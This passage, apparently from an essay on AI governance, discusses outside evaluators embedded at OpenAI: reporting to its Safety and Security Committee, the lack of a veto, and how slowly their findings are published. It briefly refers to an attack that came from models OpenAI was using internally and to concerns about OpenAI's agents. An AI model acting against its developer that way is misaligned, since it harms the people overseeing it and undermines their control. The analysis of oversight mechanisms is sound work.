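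Reports can also reach people who do have a veto. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions to it. The committee has depended heavily on management for information, so these reports could make its veto more useful. The directors would also find it harder to say that nobody had told them about a problem.

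Having no veto may help an evaluator learn more. Adams and Ferreira's argument for friendly boards applies here, since a company has less to fear from showing a bad result to someone who can't stop its product. METR made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol when it welcomed the chance to try evaluations without the "additional friction" of formal oversight. Many of the details that now worry outsiders about OpenAI's agents are public because the company voluntarily gave METR access.

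But publication works slowly. Wijk and colleagues' report appeared more than six weeks after the attack began, which is fast for an investigation but too late to inform a decision about whether to stop the agents. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although the attack came from models OpenAI was using internally. Known cases of a developer delaying a release because of an outside evaluator's report are also hard to find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

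The embedded program at OpenAI was only beginning in December 2026. Transluce's team was due to start early that month. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work followed by public reports, so neither group's findings were due before 2027.
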